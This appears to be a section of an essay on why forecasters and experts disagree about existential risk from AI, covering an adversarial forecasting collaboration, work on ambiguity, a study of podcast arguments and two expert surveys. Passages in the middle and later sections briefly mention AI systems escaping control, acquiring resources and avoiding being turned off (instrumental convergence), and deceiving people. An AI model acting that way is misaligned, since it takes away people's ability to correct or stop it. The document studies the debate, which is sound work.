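The participants were estimating a probability, and the reasons they gave concerned what would happen. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups differed over how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that endangered them, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The groups also relied on different comparisons. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans had wiped out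 many large mammals. These are different beliefs, even if no test before 2030 can do much to choose between them. The difficulty of testing them does not show that the disagreement is really about values.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered a longer period and more kinds of harm. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. The table gives the median estimates. The periods don't add up exactly to the total because each median was calculated separately.

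| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. Some skeptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, and thought AI would be slow to gain physical abilities.

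Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over a thousand years, and people who know very little may all tend towards middling estimates. But if we take the estimates at face value, most of the disagreement is about when a disaster would happen. How much this matters to a developer depends on its values. One that cares only about this century would find the concerned group's forecast more than four times as alarming as the skeptics', while one that cares equally about every century would find the two forecasts almost equally bad.

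### Whether caution could produce the gap

Some skeptics were not reassured by their own low estimates. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity, because both were far too high. Those probabilities were close to the two groups' median estimates for the death of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, which were 1% among skeptics and 32% among concerned participants.

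Skeptics were also much more likely to count precaution among the best arguments for concern. The argument is that an extremely dangerous possibility calls for care even when it is unlikely, so someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in five hardly needs it.

These remarks suggest that the two groups tolerated similar amounts of risk but had different beliefs about how much there was. They are weak evidence, because they come from a few people, and a forecaster can call a risk too high without giving anything up. But if the remarks are typical, whether the groups would agree about a policy depends on the limit they share. Suppose each group thought a policy carried the same risk it had estimated for AI as a whole. If both would accept at most a 0.05% chance of existential catastrophe, both would reject the policy. If both would accept up to 1%, the median skeptic, who estimated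 0.12%, would support it, and the median concerned participant, who estimated 20%, would oppose it.

Suppose a person believed the skeptics' 0.12% but reported the probability that they would act on. For caution alone to produce the gap, the reported probability would have to be 20%, about 167 times higher. Under expected shortfall, the person would have to average over the worst 0.6% of cases to reach that figure.

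Someone that cautious would treat any known risk of 0.6% or more as certain. They would be willing to pay a parcel's full value to insure it if the courier lost 6 parcels in every 1,000. Developer B's rule would raise 0.12% only to 0.48%, and the level that the Basel Committee sets for banks would raise it to 4.8%. A smoother rule, such as Buchak's formula, doesn't help much. It gives the right number if the risk function is p¹⁸⁶, but someone with that function would act on a known 1% risk as if it were about 85%.

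This makes risk aversion a very poor explanation of the gap between the two medians. It is less clearly ruled out for smaller gaps. The highest final estimate among the skeptics was 2%, and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%. Averaging over the worst 83% of cases would raise 2% to 2.4%. Raising the 2022 tournament's lower median of 0.38% to its higher one of 3% would require averaging over only the worst 13%. However, both projects asked for probabilities, not decisions, so attitudes to risk could have affected the answers only if people exaggerated them out of caution.

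Differences in stakes can't explain the forecasts either, but they could easily outweigh the differences between forecasts in a decision. A risk-neutral person who put the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% would act like one who put it at 20% if they counted the loss about 208 times as heavily. Someone who counts only people alive today and someone who also counts every future generation could differ by more than that in how heavily they count the loss. Even a 167-fold difference in probability therefore doesn't guarantee that the person with the higher forecast would be more reluctant to deploy.

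### What a single probability leaves out

Ambiguity could also make people with very different forecasts act alike. Lohn argues that a single probability hides how much of a person's view is ignorance, and shows that a 25% estimate could represent two very different views. The first two rows of the table are Lohn's, and the third applies the same method to the skeptics' 0.12%. *Plausibility* is 100% minus the certainty that no catastrophe will happen.

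| Certain of catastrophe | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 99.7% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0832 | 0.9167 | 0.12% | 91.7% |

Suppose each of these people is extremely averse to ambiguity and prepares for the highest probability that their evidence doesn't rule out. The people in the second and third rows would then act almost identically, although their forecasts differ by a factor of about 200. The people in the first two rows have the same forecast but would act very differently.

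Nobody could live by such a strict rule, since it would forbid almost anything new. But a milder aversion to ambiguity would have a similar, smaller effect, so we can't tell from a forecast alone how far ambiguity would influence a person's decision. Lohn also warns that plausibility isn't always an upper limit on probability, particularly after an analyst combines the views of experts who contradict each other.

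One objection to Lohn is that a risk-neutral person who doesn't mind ambiguity needs only the probability. If developer A must deploy now or never, it should treat both versions of 25% alike. But if A could wait, ignorance would matter even to A, because someone with little evidence has more to learn from a good test. Lohn's remedy takes little effort in any case, since anyone who asks an expert for a probability can also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

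Participants in the adversarial collaboration acknowledged their ignorance. One concerned participant called their forecast a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate", and many on both sides stressed how unreliable long-term forecasts are. Rosenberg and colleagues published single probabilities, so we don't know which rested on evidence and which were close to guesses.

The form of a question can matter even more than the group that answers it. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a survey about human extinction by 2100. When the institute asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds of 1 in some number, and gave examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first estimate is 750,000 times the second. Hardly anyone can hold both beliefs, so many respondents probably had no definite belief before they saw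 the question.

This effect makes the level of any single estimate doubtful, and is a serious problem when comparing figures from different surveys. It doesn't explain why the skeptics and the concerned group differed, because both answered the same questions.

Researchers can also misread answers to a clear question. In 2025, the institute asked a panel of experts what share of the panel would choose a "rapid progress" scenario as the best description of AI in 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first presented as the probability of rapid progress. An update to *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, records the correction. The predicted share can be far from the probability. An expert who felt sure that AI would end up between two scenarios might predict that the panel would split evenly between them, without thinking that either had a 50% chance of coming true.

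### Arguments on a podcast

Forecasts show how far people differ but not why. In *Why They Disagree*, the business-school researchers Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong looked for the reasons in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews. They used several language models to extract guests' conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind each one. The models sorted the premises into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims, and judgments about what is desirable.

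On existential risk, guests reached 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and the models classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory. The models then searched each contradictory pair for *root* differences, which would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences. The table compares the types of root difference with the types of premise that speakers used.

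| Type | Share of root differences | Share of premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluation | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions account for the rest. Given how often speakers mentioned each topic, they disagreed about causes and forecasts more often than we would expect, and about facts and values less often.

One pair is the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and people to develop countermeasures along the way. Yampolskiy thinks that permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible, and that a single failure could be final. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will develop slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and whether other AI systems could contain a failure.

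People often leave their values unstated, so the method might miss differences in values. The models tried to fill in missing premises, and inferred about two fifths of the evaluations this way. They also found that when guests discussed a different subject, AI companions, about a third of their differences concerned values, such as whether a relationship with a machine could be as good as one with a person. The method can therefore detect differences in values, at least when they concern which outcomes are good.

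It is much less suited to detecting differences in risk attitude, which have no category of their own. If A and B appeared on the podcast, they would agree about every fact, cause and forecast, and about the value of each outcome. The models might classify B's reluctance as an evaluation, or they might miss it because A and B agree about which outcomes are desirable.

Risk attitude could also be misclassified as a belief. The models classified one of Yampolskiy's premises, that existential risks allow no second chance, as a fact. It is one, but people usually mention it to argue that we should be especially reluctant to take such a risk. Values and attitudes together could therefore account for more than 11.1% of the disagreement.

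The percentages also count differences without measuring how much each one matters. Two people might disagree about three causes and one value, and the value might determine both people's conclusions. Podcast guests also have the usual incentive of public speakers to present a conflict of values as a factual one.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong point out that the adversarial collaboration reached a similar conclusion by a very different method. This is useful support because people who argue for weeks have more chances to reveal their values than guests in separate interviews. The support would be stronger if the organizers had not recruited people because their probability estimates differed.

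### Two surveys of experts

Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether people's beliefs about AI are related to the policies they prefer. Field received answers from 111 people, about a tenth of those he approached. Their opinions formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a tool we can control, and people in the other saw it as an agent we might not be able to control.

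The survey defined *artificial general intelligence* as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Respondents who wanted it soon tended to agree that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, averaging 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who never wanted anyone to build it averaged 1.8. We would expect this if beliefs about control determine how quickly people want to proceed. But the causation could also run the other way, since someone eager for the technology has a reason to believe it can be turned off.

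Many respondents knew little about the arguments for concern. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being turned off. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas, though this may be because people who are already worried read more about safety. Field suggests that better explanations might help. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration studied the arguments at length and barely changed their minds, which gives little reason for optimism about this.

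Field's results also suggest that people can think catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and still take them seriously. About 43% of respondents agreed that people generally overstate these risks, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report a much larger survey that used the *Delphi method*. In late 2025, 272 experts gave anonymous estimates for 24 kinds of AI risk, read each other's reasons and could revise their answers over three rounds. If companies and governments took no new measures, the panel's average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe within five years was at least 10% for each of 18 risks. With practical safety measures, the average estimate still exceeded 10% for five risks and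 5% for all 24.

The highest-ranked risk was AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons, at 21.5%. This is close to the concerned group's 20% for existential catastrophe by 2100, but the two figures are for different events. In the Delphi study, a catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or severe harm to something intangible such as democracy, so a very costly cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone.

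The scale therefore includes a judgment about stakes. It puts a million deaths on the same level as a loss of $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms on each level may not be equally bad and that experts may have focused on different ones. Two experts who expected the same events could have given different probabilities if one was thinking about money and the other about lives.

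The published averages also don't show how much the experts disagreed. The range around the 21.5%, from 16.9% to 26.4%, indicates how precisely the study measured the panel's average. We can't tell from it whether most experts were near 20% or some said 1% and others 60%.

### Forecasters and the people who deploy

Few of the people in these studies decide whether to release an AI model. The participants in the adversarial collaboration were mainly superforecasters and safety researchers. Only about a sixth of Field's respondents worked in industry, and an engineer at an AI company may have no more influence over a release than an academic does. Saeri and colleagues kept their experts' answers anonymous, so nobody can tell which, if any, came from AI developers.

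The podcast guests include Sam Altman, whose company has had to make such decisions. But Koçak, Puranam and Truong compared his views on jobs, rather than catastrophe, with those of the investor Ray Dalio. The two men agreed that AI would eliminate some jobs. They disagreed on two causal questions, including whether the gains would spread widely, and on two questions of value, including whether a change that is good on average requires urgent help for the people it harms. If a disagreement about catastrophe also involved both kinds of question, more evidence about AI would settle only part of it.

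The people who run AI companies may also differ systematically from the forecasters. Someone who thinks AI has a 20% chance of ending civilization might refuse to work on it or join a company to make AI safer. Developers also see test results that outsiders don't. Some leaders have publicly given risk estimates closer to the concerned group's than to the skeptics', yet their companies still release models.

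Skeptics and developers also have different stakes. The Delphi panel judged that developers of general-purpose AI were among those most responsible for managing its risks, while users and the general public were most vulnerable to them. A skeptic who thinks a 1% risk is too high would be among the people bearing it. A developer who also estimates the risk at 1%, and has the same attitude to risk, might still accept it because the developer would also receive much of the gain.
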